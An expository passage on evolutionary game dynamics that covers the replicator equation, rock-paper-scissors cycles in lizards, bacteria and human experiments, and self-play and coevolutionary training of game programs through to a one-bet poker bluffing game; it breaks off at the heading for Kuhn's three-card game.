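The definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy identifies a resting point, but it doesn't describe how a population that starts elsewhere will change. Taylor and Jonker published an equation for that change in 1978. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) surveys what mathematicians have since proved about the equation.

Suppose a population contains $N_i$ individuals of type $i$. They meet at random, and their offspring are of the same type as they are. Each individual reproduces at a background rate $c$ plus its average payoff $\pi_i$, so

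$$\frac{dN_i}{dt} = N_i\,(c + \pi_i).$$

The whole population then grows at the rate $c + \bar\pi$, where $\bar\pi$ is the average payoff of all its members. The share of type $i$ is $x_i = N_i/N$, where $N$ is the size of the whole population. The growth rate of a ratio is the growth rate of the numerator minus that of the denominator. The background rate therefore cancels, which leaves the replicator equation:

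$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(\pi_i - \bar\pi).$$

A type's share grows if the type earns more than average and shrinks if it earns less. The equation is the same whether the population as a whole is growing or shrinking. A type with a share of zero stays at zero, because selection only changes the shares of types already present. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that strategies can also spread when individuals learn them or copy them from each other, so the equation isn't limited to genes.

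Every evolutionarily stable strategy attracts the paths that start near it. If a path starts with all types present and converges to a point, that point is a Nash equilibrium. But a path may never converge, and rock-paper-scissors is the simplest game in which this happens.

### Solving rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a win earns $a$ points, a loss costs $b$ points and a tie earns nothing. The ordinary game has $a = b = 1$. If the shares of rock, paper and scissors in the population are $r$, $p$ and $s$, the payoffs are

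- $as - bp$ for rock
- $ar - bs$ for paper
- $ap - br$ for scissors.

Multiplying each payoff by its share and adding up gives the population's average payoff, $\bar\pi = (a-b)(rp + ps + sr)$.

The solution comes from following the product of the three shares, $rps$. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. By the replicator equation, this sum is the three payoffs added together, minus three times the average. The payoffs add up to $a - b$, so

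$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln(rps) = (a-b)\bigl[1 - 3(rp + ps + sr)\bigr] = \frac{a-b}{2}\bigl[(r-p)^2 + (p-s)^2 + (s-r)^2\bigr].$$

The last step uses $r + p + s = 1$. The squares can't be negative, and they are all zero only when the three shares are equal, so everywhere else the sign of $a - b$ determines whether the product rises or falls.

The product is largest, 1/27, when each share is one third, and it is zero when any type is missing. In a triangle whose corners stand for all rock, all paper and all scissors, the points with the same product form a closed loop around the centre. Loops with a smaller product lie further out. This gives three cases:

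- If $a > b$, the product rises. The path crosses from each loop to a smaller one and spirals in to one third each.
- If $a < b$, the product falls, and the path spirals out towards the edges.
- If $a = b$, the product never changes. The path stays on its loop and returns to where it started.

As a check, take a population with half rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors. The product of the shares is 1/32 and the squared differences between them add up to 1/8, so the product should change at a rate of $(a-b)/16$ times its value per unit of time. The next table shows the change in each share, calculated directly from the replicator equation.

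| | Payoffs (rock, paper, scissors) | Average payoff | Change in the shares per unit of time | Growth rate of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 2$, $b = 1$ | 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 0.3125 | −0.031, +0.109, −0.078 | +1/16 |
| $a = 1$, $b = 1$ | 0, 0.25, −0.25 | 0 | 0, +0.063, −0.063 | 0 |
| $a = 1$, $b = 2$ | −0.25, 0, −0.75 | −0.3125 | +0.031, +0.078, −0.109 | −1/16 |

In all three cases, paper is growing and scissors are shrinking because rock is so common. When wins count for more than losses, rock is already declining. When losses count for more, rock is still growing and the population overshoots. When they count equally, rock is exactly at its peak, and the population then follows the loop $rps = 1/32$, on which each share swings between 19.1% and 50%.

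The time a lap takes is easy to find near the centre. Take $a = b = 1$, and let $\rho$, $\eta$ and $\sigma$ be the small deviations of rock, paper and scissors from one third. The replicator equation is then approximately

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = \tfrac13(\sigma - \eta), \qquad \frac{d\eta}{dt} = \tfrac13(\rho - \sigma), \qquad \frac{d\sigma}{dt} = \tfrac13(\eta - \rho).$$

Differentiating the first equation, substituting the other two and using $\rho + \eta + \sigma = 0$ gives $d^2\rho/dt^2 = -\rho/3$. This is the equation of a pendulum making small swings, with a period of $2\pi\sqrt3$, or about 10.9 time units. Larger loops take longer, and the one through the starting point above takes about 11.3.

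The same calculation for $a = 2$ and $b = 1$ gives a lap of about 7.3 time units, during which the distance from the centre shrinks to 30% of its initial value. With $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, a lap takes just as long, but the distance more than triples.

The even mixture of rock, paper and scissors is evolutionarily stable only if $a > b$. Every strategy earns $(a-b)/3$ against it, and it earns $(a-b)/3$ against every strategy. A newcomer that plays the three moves with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$ earns $(a-b)(rp + ps + sr)$ against its own kind. If $a > b$, this is less than the mixture earns against the newcomer, so the mixture is stable. In the ordinary game, where $a = b$, the mixture is still a Nash equilibrium but isn't evolutionarily stable.

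In 1980, Zeeman proved a more general result for games in which the three wins and three losses may all differ in size. If a tie earns nothing, the population spirals in when the product of the wins exceeds the product of the losses, and spirals out when it is smaller. Hofbauer and Sigmund add that with three strategies, the replicator equation never has an isolated closed loop, one that nearby paths approach, so it can't explain a cycle that settles down to a particular size.

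### The average over a lap

In the ordinary game, the average over a closed loop is exactly the equilibrium, although the population never visits it. Rock's payoff is $s - p$ and the average payoff is zero, so the logarithm of rock's share changes at the rate $s - p$. After a full lap, rock's share is back where it began, and the total change in its logarithm is zero. The average of $s$ over the lap must therefore equal the average of $p$. The same argument for paper shows that $r$ and $s$ have equal averages. All three averages are then equal, and since they add up to one, each is one third. (In larger zero-sum games, paths needn't close exactly, but they still return arbitrarily close to their starting points.)

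Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that if losses count for more than wins, the average may never settle. Much as in Shapley's game, this happens because the population stays near each corner of the triangle for longer and longer periods. While nearly everyone plays rock, the few remaining scissors players lose almost every game, and their share shrinks at the rate $b$. After a stay of length $T$, it has fallen by a factor of $e^{-bT}$. Then paper takes over, scissors start to win, and their share grows at the rate $a$. The stay at paper ends when that share has recovered, which takes a time of $bT/a$, so each stay is $b/a$ times as long as the one before. If $b$ is twice $a$, each stay takes up about half of all the time so far when it ends, and the average keeps swinging toward one corner after another.

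In the equation, a share can recover no matter how small it becomes, but in a real, finite population, a small enough share means that no individuals are left.

### Lizards

The best-known biological example is the side-blotched lizard, *Uta stansburiana*, which matures in a year. *The rock-paper-scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies* (Sinervo and Lively, 1996) describes a population in California's inner Coast Range whose males have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males are very aggressive and defend large territories. Blue males are less aggressive and defend smaller ones. Yellow males defend no territory and sneak into other males' territories to mate.

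According to UC Santa Cruz's lecture notes *The Evolutionary Stable Strategy (ESS)*, yellow males fool orange males by looking like receptive females and imitating the rapid head bobs with which a female rejects a male. Blue males, who guard their mates, recognise the yellow males and chase them off, but they lose fights with orange males. So orange beats blue, blue beats yellow, and yellow beats orange.

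Sinervo and Lively followed the population on a 250-metre sandstone outcrop from 1990 to 1995. They marked every adult, mapped home ranges from daily observations, and worked out how many females each male had to himself and how many he shared. Between 1991 and 1995, they mapped the ranges of 62 to 127 males a year. Blue males were common in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995.

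They also measured how a male's neighbours affected his success, and each link of the circle showed up in at least one year:

- In 1992, a blue male had sole access to 0.11 fewer females for every orange neighbour. In 1993, an orange male had sole access to 1.10 more for every blue neighbour.
- In 1992, every orange neighbour gave a yellow male sole access to 0.23 more females and a further 0.54 in shared access.
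- Every yellow neighbour gave a blue male 0.25 more females in shared access.

Five years of data cover only one lap, however. They can't show whether the cycle repeats, still less whether it shrinks or grows.

Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, used a longer record, with annual counts from the original population since 1990 and from three more that they had started in 1999 on other rock outcrops. They stocked the new populations with lizards from laboratory crosses, so that orange genes were the most common in one, blue in another and yellow in the third. Using all the counts, they looked for the payoff table that best reproduced the year-to-year changes when put into the replicator equation.

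In the fitted table, the best replies still form a cycle, but each colour does worse than the other two when it is common. In a mostly orange population, yellow males do best, and even blue males do better than orange ones. In the notation used above, a loss is better than a tie, so $b$ is negative. The population should therefore spiral in quickly to about 38% orange, 40% blue and 22% yellow. Even from near a corner of the triangle, it should come within sampling error of that mix in five to eight years.

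Friedman and colleagues attribute the lasting cycles to changes in the payoffs. Summer heat and population density affect the three colours differently, so the equilibrium that the population moves toward shifts every year. In many years it lies on an edge of the triangle, where one colour is missing. Because the four populations shared the same weather, this would also explain why they were cycling roughly in step within ten years, even though they began with very different mixtures.

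All this work assumed that a lizard's colour depends on one gene with three variants. Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, found only two. Comparing the genomes of 44 orange and 45 blue males, they traced the difference to a single stretch of DNA that regulates a nearby gene. It comes in an orange version and a blue version. All 44 orange males had two orange versions, and 42 of the 45 blue males had at least one blue version. (The three exceptions may be mistakes made when classifying the lizards in the field.)

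Yellow males had no version of their own. Of the 20 that Corl and colleagues tested, 16 had at least one blue version, as blue males do. They conclude that a male with the blue version usually turns blue if he can win a territory, and otherwise turns yellow and sneaks matings. Earlier field workers had seen some yellow males turn blue late in the season, typically when a territory became free.

Fourteen years of field surveys support this. Blue and yellow tended to be common in the same years, and both were rare when orange was common. If the colours came from three gene variants, each should instead be slightly rarer when another is common. But the shared pattern of blue and yellow fits poorly with the early 1990s, when the two peaked in different years.

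The lizards' cycle of advantages still holds under the new genetics. But the replicator equation doesn't fit them well, because it assumes that offspring are the same type as their parent, and blue and yellow fathers don't always have sons of their own colour. The estimates by Friedman and colleagues also depend on the older genetic scheme, because the team inferred the number of each gene variant from the lizards' colours.

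Corl and colleagues simulated both schemes, using payoffs from earlier field studies. Some versions of the two-variant model cycled, and one had a six-generation cycle, close to the five years seen in nature. The three-variant model took 44 generations to complete a cycle. They also ran 1,000-generation simulations with a population of 100, in which chance can eliminate a variant. The three-variant model lost at least one variant in 91% of runs. The two-variant model lost one in 3% of runs when 40% of the males with a blue version turned yellow, and in no runs when the split between blue and yellow adjusted to how common orange was.

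The new genetics also helps explain how such a game could begin. If rock, paper and scissors each need their own mutation, paper appears in a population of rock and drives it out before scissors can arise. A single mutation that produces two strategies, depending on circumstances, avoids this problem.

### Bacteria

Whether all three types survive in a finite population can depend on who meets whom. Kerr and colleagues (2002) tested this with three strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* in *Local dispersal promotes biodiversity in a real-life game of rock–paper–scissors*. One strain makes a toxin, another is sensitive to it, and the third is resistant. The toxin kills the sensitive strain. The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one because resistance slows growth. The resistant strain outgrows the toxin maker because producing the toxin slows growth further.

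According to *Multi-strategy evolutionary games*, all three strains survived when the bacteria interacted only with close neighbours, as they do on the surface of a plate, but a single strain took over when they mixed freely, as in a shaken flask.

In the flask, every cell is exposed to the toxin, so the sensitive strain soon dies out, and the resistant strain then outcompetes the toxin maker. The replicator equation assumes the same kind of mixing, with individuals meeting at random. On a plate, the strains grow in patches and compete only where patches touch. The toxin maker advances into a sensitive patch in one place while a resistant patch advances into the toxin maker's in another. The patches keep moving, but a strain that disappears from one spot survives elsewhere on the plate.

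### People

People playing rock-paper-scissors in a laboratory can adjust far faster than lizards can evolve, but for a long time experiments showed little sign of cycles. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, found three earlier studies of such games:

- In 2006, Engle-Warnick and Hopkins had the same two people play each other repeatedly. They saw some cyclical play, with some evidence that it was stronger in a game whose equilibrium should be unstable.
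- In 2010, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins themselves ran 12 sessions of 12 people, in random pairs, with a fourth action that was never the best choice. The data were noisy and showed no cycles.
- In 2012, Hoffman and colleagues ran 30 sessions of eight people over 100 rounds. A loss cost 1 point, and a win earned 0.1, 1 or 3 points. Average play was close to one third each, and it was further away only when a win earned 0.1. They reported no cycles either.

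Cason and colleagues suspected that slow, simultaneous rounds were hiding the cycles. In their new experiment, each player in a group of eight scored against the group's average strategy and could pick any mixture of the three actions by clicking on a triangle. Colours on the triangle showed each mixture's current payoff. Each period lasted three minutes. Players saw the actions labelled only A, B and C. The games had the following payoffs for the row player.

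| | Stable game: against rock, paper, scissors | Unstable game: against rock, paper, scissors |
|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 36, 24, 66 | 60, 0, 66 |
| **Paper** | 96, 36, 30 | 72, 60, 30 |
| **Scissors** | 24, 96, 36 | 0, 72, 60 |

Both games have the same equilibrium, in which players choose rock and paper a quarter of the time each and scissors half the time, for an average payoff of 48. In the stable game, a win earns 30 or 60 points more than a tie, and a loss earns only 6 or 12 fewer. In the unstable game, a win earns only 6 or 12 points more than a tie, and a loss earns 30 or 60 fewer. A second unstable game reverses which move beats which, so the population should rotate in the opposite direction.

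The experiment compared four ways for players to adjust their choices. In the "slow" version, a player's mixture moved gradually towards the point they clicked, taking ten seconds to cross from one corner to another. In the "instant" version, it jumped straight to that point. The other two versions divided the period into 20 rounds of nine seconds. Players could choose any mixture in one of them, and only a single action in the other. Eleven groups took part, and Cason and colleagues collected data from six groups for each of the nine combinations of game and adjustment they tried.

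The groups cycled around the equilibrium under slow adjustment. In sample periods, Cason and colleagues counted about a dozen cycles in the stable game, ten in the unstable game and eleven in the reversed game, where the cycles ran in the opposite direction, as predicted. Instant adjustment gave faster and more jagged cycles. In the stable game, the groups crossed a line drawn outward from the equilibrium 24.1 times per period in the expected direction and 5.8 times in the opposite direction.

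Cycles were hardest to find in the stable game played in rounds, the format closest to the earlier experiments, where neither version showed a consistent direction of rotation. The unstable game showed a statistically significant rotation even when played in rounds.

The cycles differ from the replicator equation's predictions in two ways. In the unstable game, the equation predicts a spiral out to the edges of the triangle, but the groups always stayed well inside. In the stable game, it predicts that the cycles die out, but they persisted. They usually shrank from one period to the next, but even in later periods the groups' shares remained a straight-line distance of about 0.1 from the equilibrium. Cason and colleagues suggest that people choose the best response only approximately and adjust in steps large enough to overshoot.

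In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2014), Zhijian Wang, Bin Xu and Hai-Jun Zhou found cycles even when people played in separate rounds. They had 360 students play 300 rounds in groups of six, with random pairs in each round. On average, the students chose each action about a third of the time, but the mix of actions in the groups rotated slowly and persistently. They explained the rotation with a model in which a player's chance of repeating or changing an action depends on whether the last round was a win, a loss or a tie. Earlier studies may have missed this slow rotation because it is hard to see in short runs with few players.

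### The average of a cycle that isn't a closed loop

In the ordinary game, the average position over a lap is the equilibrium, but the unstable game in the laboratory should behave differently. If a population always moves straight towards its current best response, its path in this game settles on a triangle around the equilibrium, called a Shapley polygon after the cycle Shapley found in 1964. At one corner the population is 78% paper, at another 69% rock and at the last 89% scissors. The average position on this triangle is 24% rock, 31% paper and 45% scissors, with an average payoff of 51.1, whereas the equilibrium has equal amounts of rock and paper and a payoff of 48. The prediction for the reversed game is the same with rock and paper swapped.

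Cason and colleagues compared both predictions with the average play of their groups.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium, all games** | 25% | 25% | 50% | 48 |
| **Polygon average, unstable game** | 24% | 31% | 45% | 51.1 |
| Instant adjustment | 25% | 32% | 44% | 49.8 |
| Slow adjustment | 23% | 28% | 49% | 49.1 |
| Rounds, any mixture | 23% | 34% | 43% | 49.7 |
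| Rounds, single actions | 21% | 34% | 46% | 50.7 |
| **Polygon average, reversed game** | 31% | 24% | 45% | 51.1 |
| Slow adjustment | 30% | 24% | 46% | 48.8 |

Statistical tests rejected the equilibrium in all five cases and the polygon average in only two. The polygon average correctly predicts which action people will choose more often than at equilibrium, and that this action changes when the circle is reversed. It also predicts that people will earn more than 48 points, as they did in every case. Players on the triangle bunch together and tie more often, and a tie is worth 60 points in the unstable games.

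The excess of paper also appeared in the stable game, which has no such triangle, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. When people chose a single action each round, they played paper 32% of the time in the stable game and 34% in the unstable one. Average payoffs separate the games more clearly, ranging from 47.6 to 48.0 in the four versions of the stable game and from 48.8 to 50.7 in the unstable versions.

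## Computer programs that trained against themselves, 1992 to 2006

Cycles that do no harm in a lizard population are a failure in self-play training, where the programmer wants a strong player. In the 1990s, a backgammon program trained against itself played nearly as well as the best humans, while similar experiments in other games produced cycles. Researchers tried to explain the difference, and by 2006 they had devised several ways to keep a learner from losing the ability to beat old opponents.

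### TD-Gammon

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their pieces in opposite directions around a board. A player who lands on a lone enemy piece sends it back to the start. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes TD-Gammon, a program that learned the game by playing both sides. It uses a neural network, a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers called weights, to estimate from a board position how the game will end. The program applies the network to every position it could move to and picks the best one. After each move, it adjusts the weights to bring its estimates for earlier positions closer to its newest estimate. At the end of the game, it uses the actual result in place of the newest estimate. This method is called temporal difference (TD) learning.

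The network's weights started out random, so the first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, while games between humans last 50 to 60. After a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit enemy pieces and protect its own. After 200,000 games, a network that received only the positions of the pieces played as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

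Tesauro then added the hand-designed inputs that Neurogammon had used, such as the strength of a blockade. The resulting program, TD-Gammon, lost 13 points in 51 games against three leading players in 1991 and 7 points in 38 games at the 1992 World Cup of Backgammon. A later version lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. TD-Gammon also changed how experts play some opening rolls. For 30 years, nearly all of them had advanced a single piece to a risky forward point, but they switched after TD-Gammon rated a different move higher.

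Tesauro thought the dice were part of the explanation. They lead the program into a wide range of positions, and they help bring every game to an end, so even a random player eventually gets a result to learn from. They also make the chance of winning change smoothly from one position to the next. Without dice, a program that trains against itself may see only a narrow set of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that looks good within that set. Tesauro noted that earlier self-play programs for checkers and Go had run into this problem.

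### Hill-climbing with dice

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, argued that most of TD-Gammon's success came from the game itself and self-play. They tested this by replacing temporal difference learning with about the simplest method available. Their network had 3,980 weights, all starting at zero. At each step they copied the current champion, made small random changes to the copy, and played the two against each other. In the first version, a copy that won more than half the games became the new champion.

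The players improved quickly and then became mediocre, because a worse player often wins a short match by luck. Pollack and Blair made three changes:

- The two networks played each game twice with the same dice, swapping sides.
- A winning challenger moved the champion's weights only 5% of the way towards its own.
- The challenger at first had to win three games out of four, later five out of six, and finally seven out of eight.

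After 100,000 steps the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a fairly good program that Tesauro had trained on human preferences. It also beat the champions saved after 1,000 and 10,000 steps, so the training hadn't simply cycled.

Pollack and Blair also ran a version in which the champion and the challenger each played a fixed third network. Learning was fast at first against a weak opponent but slight after that, and it was slow at the start against a strong one. Using the champion as the opponent worked better than using any of the fixed networks, as one would expect if close matches are the most informative.

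The dice matter in backgammon because they keep games open. When the champion played itself, each side's chance of winning typically stayed between 15% and 85% while the two sides could still hit each other, so almost any move could affect the result. In chess or tic-tac-toe, a learner playing itself can settle into repeated draws or one familiar style of game, and neither side then exposes the other's weaknesses. Pollack and Blair call this a "mediocre stable state". They suspected that backgammon players do beat each other in cycles, but that these cycles might help by keeping the learner from settling too early.

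They also suggested that rock-paper-scissors cycles are a problem only in games that are not zero-sum, since suitable forms of self-play converge in zero-sum games. But the simplest form of self-play cycles forever in rock-paper-scissors, which is itself zero-sum. Backgammon's advantage is instead that both players see the whole board, so an optimal player never needs to randomise, whereas every fixed choice in rock-paper-scissors loses to another.

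Tesauro disputed the comparison with TD-Gammon. In *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”* (1998), he reported that his own 1992 network of the same size won nearly 56% of its games against Pubeval, while hill-climbing reached 40% to 45%. He estimated the gap at 400 to 550 tournament rating points, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. He repeated the hill-climbing experiment, got 41%, and found that the weights had stayed so small that the network was effectively adding up separate scores for each feature of the board. Self-play and dice can therefore bring a crude method to a moderate level, but reaching TD-Gammon's level took a better learning rule.

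### Two populations

Other researchers trained populations by competitive coevolution, usually with two populations, such as simulated predators and their prey. Each individual is scored by its success against members of the other population. The best individuals in each population produce slightly altered offspring, and the process repeats. Researchers don't have to define a good player, because the opponents get harder to beat as the players improve.

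The scores, however, are only relative, so if predators catch half the prey in every generation, both sides may be improving, standing still or getting worse. In *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995), Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed testing the current champion of one population against all the earlier champions of the other. The title refers to the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

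Suppose two populations play rock-paper-scissors and take turns adopting the best response to the other's latest champion. Population A starts with rock and B answers with paper. A then moves to scissors, B to rock, A to paper, B to scissors, and A back to rock. Each new champion beats the one before it, but A's latest rock doesn't beat all of B's past champions. It beats scissors, ties with rock and loses to paper. In a transitive game, A's latest champion would beat all three.

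In 1998, Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano described this pattern in evolved predators and prey, which abandoned strategies and later rediscovered similar ones. A population can lose the ability to beat rock once no current opponent plays it, because mutations that destroy the ability don't reduce fitness until rock returns.

### The numbers game

In real games it is hard to tell why a population has stopped improving. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, therefore invented games in which a player is just a pair of numbers, so that an observer can see directly whether players are getting better. Their non-transitive game compares two players only on the number in which they are closer to each other, and the player with the higher value there wins. Player $(x_1, y_1)$ loses to $(x_2, y_2)$ if

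- $|x_1 - x_2| < |y_1 - y_2|$ and $x_1 < x_2$, or
- $|y_1 - y_2| < |x_1 - x_2|$ and $y_1 < y_2$.

Funes and Pujals give a cycle of three players in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*. $(0, 0)$ beats $(-1, 2)$ on the first number, $(-1, 2)$ beats $(2, 1)$ on the second, and $(2, 1)$ beats $(0, 0)$ on the second.

A player that is higher in both numbers always wins, so the way to improve is obvious. The trouble comes when each player is ahead in one number. The smaller gap decides the match, so the winner is behind by more than it is ahead, and the player with the lower total wins. A learner can therefore win every match and still decline:

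| Step | Player | Gaps to the previous player | Deciding number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 5) | – | – | 10 |
| 2 | (8, 6) | 3 and 1 | second, 6 against 5 | 14 |
| 3 | (3, 7) | 5 and 1 | second, 7 against 6 | 10 |
| 4 | (4, 3) | 1 and 4 | first, 4 against 3 | 7 |

After three wins in a row, the player is worse in both numbers than it was at the start.

Watson and Pollack used games like this to show how a population "chases its own tail", but non-transitivity doesn't make such a decline inevitable. Funes and Pujals analysed a hill-climber that makes a small random change at each step and keeps it if the new player beats the old one. In the numbers game, half of all changes win. Half of those raise both numbers, and the other half lower one number by more than they raise the other. If the changes are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1, an accepted change still raises each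 number by 0.12 on average. The learner therefore makes steady progress, but its average gain per accepted change is less than a third of the 0.42 it would get by keeping only changes that improved both numbers.

In some games, the winning directions balance exactly, so the accepted changes cancel out on average and the learner wanders at random. Funes and Pujals proved for a family of such games that a larger population doesn't help. In other games, the average accepted change points towards players that lose to the first player. Each new player then beats its predecessor, but its chance of losing to the first player approaches 100%.

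Bucci and Pollack showed in *Focusing versus Intransitivity* that a large class of coevolution problems closely resemble the numbers game, even though its two-number players may look artificial. Each player in these problems can be represented as a point in a space with some number of dimensions, and the rule for comparing points determines whether selection produces progress.

### Remembering old opponents

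In the mid-1990s, Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew developed a remedy called the "hall of fame". The program saves the champion of every generation and tests new players against a sample of these old champions as well as current opponents. The ability to beat rock therefore remains useful after rock has disappeared from the population. Modern leagues of neural-network agents use the same idea.

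A hall of fame preserves opponents but doesn't specify how to combine them into one strategy. If each new champion were an exact best response to the whole hall, with every member counting equally, the procedure would be fictitious play, in which only the average of the champions approaches equilibrium. In practice the response is approximate, and the program trains only against opponents that its own population has produced. Players evolved with a hall of fame have lost to players evolved without one.

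Pareto coevolution changes how the program selects players. Adding up a player's results hides which opponents it can beat, so this method treats each opponent as a separate criterion. One player dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. The program keeps the players that no one dominates. Suppose three players have the following results against three opponents:

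| | Opponent 1 | Opponent 2 | Opponent 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player P** | win | win | loss | +1 |
| **Player Q** | win | loss | loss | −1 |
| **Player R** | loss | loss | win | −1 |

Q and R have the same total, but the program removes only Q, because P dominates it. R stays because it alone beats opponent 3. This preserves rare skills but weakens selection. In rock-paper-scissors, none of the three moves dominates another, so the program keeps them all and has no basis for choosing one mixture of them over another. Dominance becomes rarer as the number of opponents grows.

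Ficici and Pollack introduced the Nash memory in *A Game-Theoretic Memory Mechanism for Coevolution*. It stores strategies found during the search and computes an equilibrium of the smaller game in which players may use only these strategies. The equilibrium's mixed strategy is the program's current answer. When the search finds a strategy that beats it, the program adds that strategy to the memory and computes a new equilibrium.

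In a version of rock-paper-scissors where rock's win over scissors counts double, a program whose memory starts with rock first adds paper, which beats rock. The equilibrium between those two moves is to play only paper, so the program next adds scissors, which beats paper. With all three moves stored, the equilibrium is rock 1/4, paper 1/2 and scissors 1/4, which no strategy beats on average.

The example works only because the program kept rock in storage while the answer was all paper. If it had discarded every strategy outside the current mixture, scissors would have replaced paper, rock would have replaced scissors, and the cycle would have continued. Ficici and Pollack say that the memory handles cycles only as far as its storage allows. The memory also makes steady progress only against strategies the search has already found, so in the example the answer's exploitability stays at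 1 until the search finds scissors.

### Evolved poker players

Poker is a harder test because the players can't see each other's cards. Halck and Dahl (2000), in *Asymmetric Co-evolution for Imperfect-Information Zero-Sum Games*, pointed out that earlier coevolutionary methods often made unjustified assumptions about how a player's strength relates to its results against others. They designed a score intended to match the goal of finding an equilibrium strategy.

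A poker program can also look strong because its opponents are weak. In a 2001 experiment by Graham Kendall and Mark Willdig, summarised in Herrmann and Mittelbach (2008), a learning player played against four whose strategies were fixed. Two of these were "tight", meaning that they played few hands, and two were "loose". One of each pair bet aggressively and the other passively. The learner played badly at first, then improved and finished ahead of all four, with the tight aggressive player second and the loose passive one last. The experiment showed that the learner could adapt to those four styles, but didn't test it against an opponent that had adapted to it.

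*Pareto coevolution* (Noble and Watson, 2001) applied Pareto selection to Texas hold'em, in which each player combines two hidden cards with five shared ones. Each opponent was another evolved player and counted as a separate criterion for selection. A strategy was a set of simple rules about which hands to play and how much to bet. One rule for the last betting round was to bet the maximum with a pair of aces or better and otherwise to fold. An opponent who noticed this could take most pots by betting first, and could fold most hands whenever the player bet.

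Noble and Watson compared the method with a conventional evolutionary algorithm, which selects on a single score, and judged the results promising. Noble's follow-up, *Finding Robust Texas Hold em Poker Strategies Using Pareto Coevolution* (2002), added deterministic crowding, in which each offspring competes for a place with the parent it most resembles. This keeps a new style of play from replacing a very different one just because it does better on average. No one could then compute a best response in full Texas hold'em, so these experiments could compare evolved players with each other but not measure their exploitability.

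Frans Oliehoek, Nikos Vlassis and Edwin de Jong used smaller forms of poker and aimed directly at equilibrium. In *Coevolutionary Nash in Poker Games* (2005), they evolved a population of strategies for each of the two players. Each strategy fixed, without randomness, what to do with every card after every sequence of bets. The program played the two populations against each other, recorded the results in a payoff table, and used linear programming to find the best mixture of strategies for each player.

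The number of possible plans multiplies with every situation where a player must choose, so listing them all quickly becomes impractical. Oliehoek and colleagues found that mixtures of relatively few plans could produce secure strategies, which guarantee a minimum average result whatever the opponent does.

The original Nash memory works only for symmetric games, in which both players have the same options and payoffs. A single hand of poker isn't symmetric, since one player has to act first. *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games* (Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis, 2006) therefore keeps a separate memory for each player. At each step, the search produces a new plan for each side, and the program tests it against the other side's current mixture. If the two new plans' winnings total more than zero, at least one side can improve, so the program stores the plans and recomputes both mixtures.

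In a zero-sum game, that sum is a lower bound on NashConv, and it equals NashConv if both new plans are exact best responses. If an exact search finds no improvement, the mixtures are at equilibrium and the method can stop. If the search is only approximate, finding no improvement may mean either that the mixtures are at equilibrium or that the search missed a plan that beats them.

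## Bluffing and the circle of counter-strategies in poker

Oliehoek and colleagues looked for mixtures of poker plans because any one plan used alone has a counter. Opponents can safely fold to the bets of a player who never bluffs, and they can call a player who always does. Each counter has its own counter, and the sequence leads back to the first plan, even in a game with three cards and one bet.

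### A game with one bet

Players A and B each put one chip, the ante, into the pot. A gets a king or a jack with equal probability. B always gets a queen, and both players know this. A can check, in which case the higher card wins the pot, or bet one more chip. If A bets, B can either fold and give up the pot or call by adding a chip. If B calls, the higher card wins.

With a king, A should always bet, because checking wins one chip and betting wins one or two. The remaining choices are how often A bluffs by betting with a jack and how often B calls. The table gives A's average winnings per hand.

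| | B always folds | B always calls |
|---|---|---|
| **A never bluffs** | 0 | 1/2 |
| **A always bluffs** | 1 | 0 |

Suppose A never bluffs. Every bet then means a king, so B should fold. If B always folds, A should bluff with every jack and win a chip per hand. B should then call every bet, which cuts A's winnings back to zero. Bluffing is useless if B always calls, so A stops bluffing, and B goes back to folding.

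If the players swap seats after every hand, the game contains an exact copy of rock-paper-scissors. Take three programs:

- Timid never bluffs and always folds.
- Sceptic never bluffs and always calls.
- Wild always bluffs and always calls.

Over two hands, one in each seat, Timid beats Sceptic by half a chip on average, because Sceptic calls when Timid bets a king, but Timid folds when Sceptic bets one. Sceptic beats Wild by the same margin because it calls Wild's bluffs, and Wild beats Timid by the same margin because Timid folds to them.

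To solve the game, let $b$ be the probability that A bluffs with a jack and $c$ the probability that B calls a bet. A king earns $1 + c$ on average. A jack loses one chip if A checks. If A bluffs, it loses two chips when B calls and wins one when B folds, for an average of $1 - 3c$. A's average winnings are therefore

$$u(b, c) = \tfrac12\,(c + 2b - 3bc).$$

A does better by bluffing with a jack than by not bluffing if B calls less than two thirds of the time, and worse if B calls more often. B does better by calling than by folding if A bluffs with more than a third of the jacks. The only equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, is for A to bluff with a third of the jacks ($b = 1/3$) and B to call two thirds of the time ($c = 2/3$). A then wins an average of 5/3 chips with a king and loses an average of one with a jack, which gives A an average gain of a third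 of a chip per hand.

Players who keep responding to each other's latest strategy spend half their time at each extreme, so their averages are $b = 1/2$ and $c = 1/2$. As in the version of rock-paper-scissors where one win counts double, these averages are not the equilibrium. Their NashConv is a quarter of a chip.

### Kuhn's three-card game

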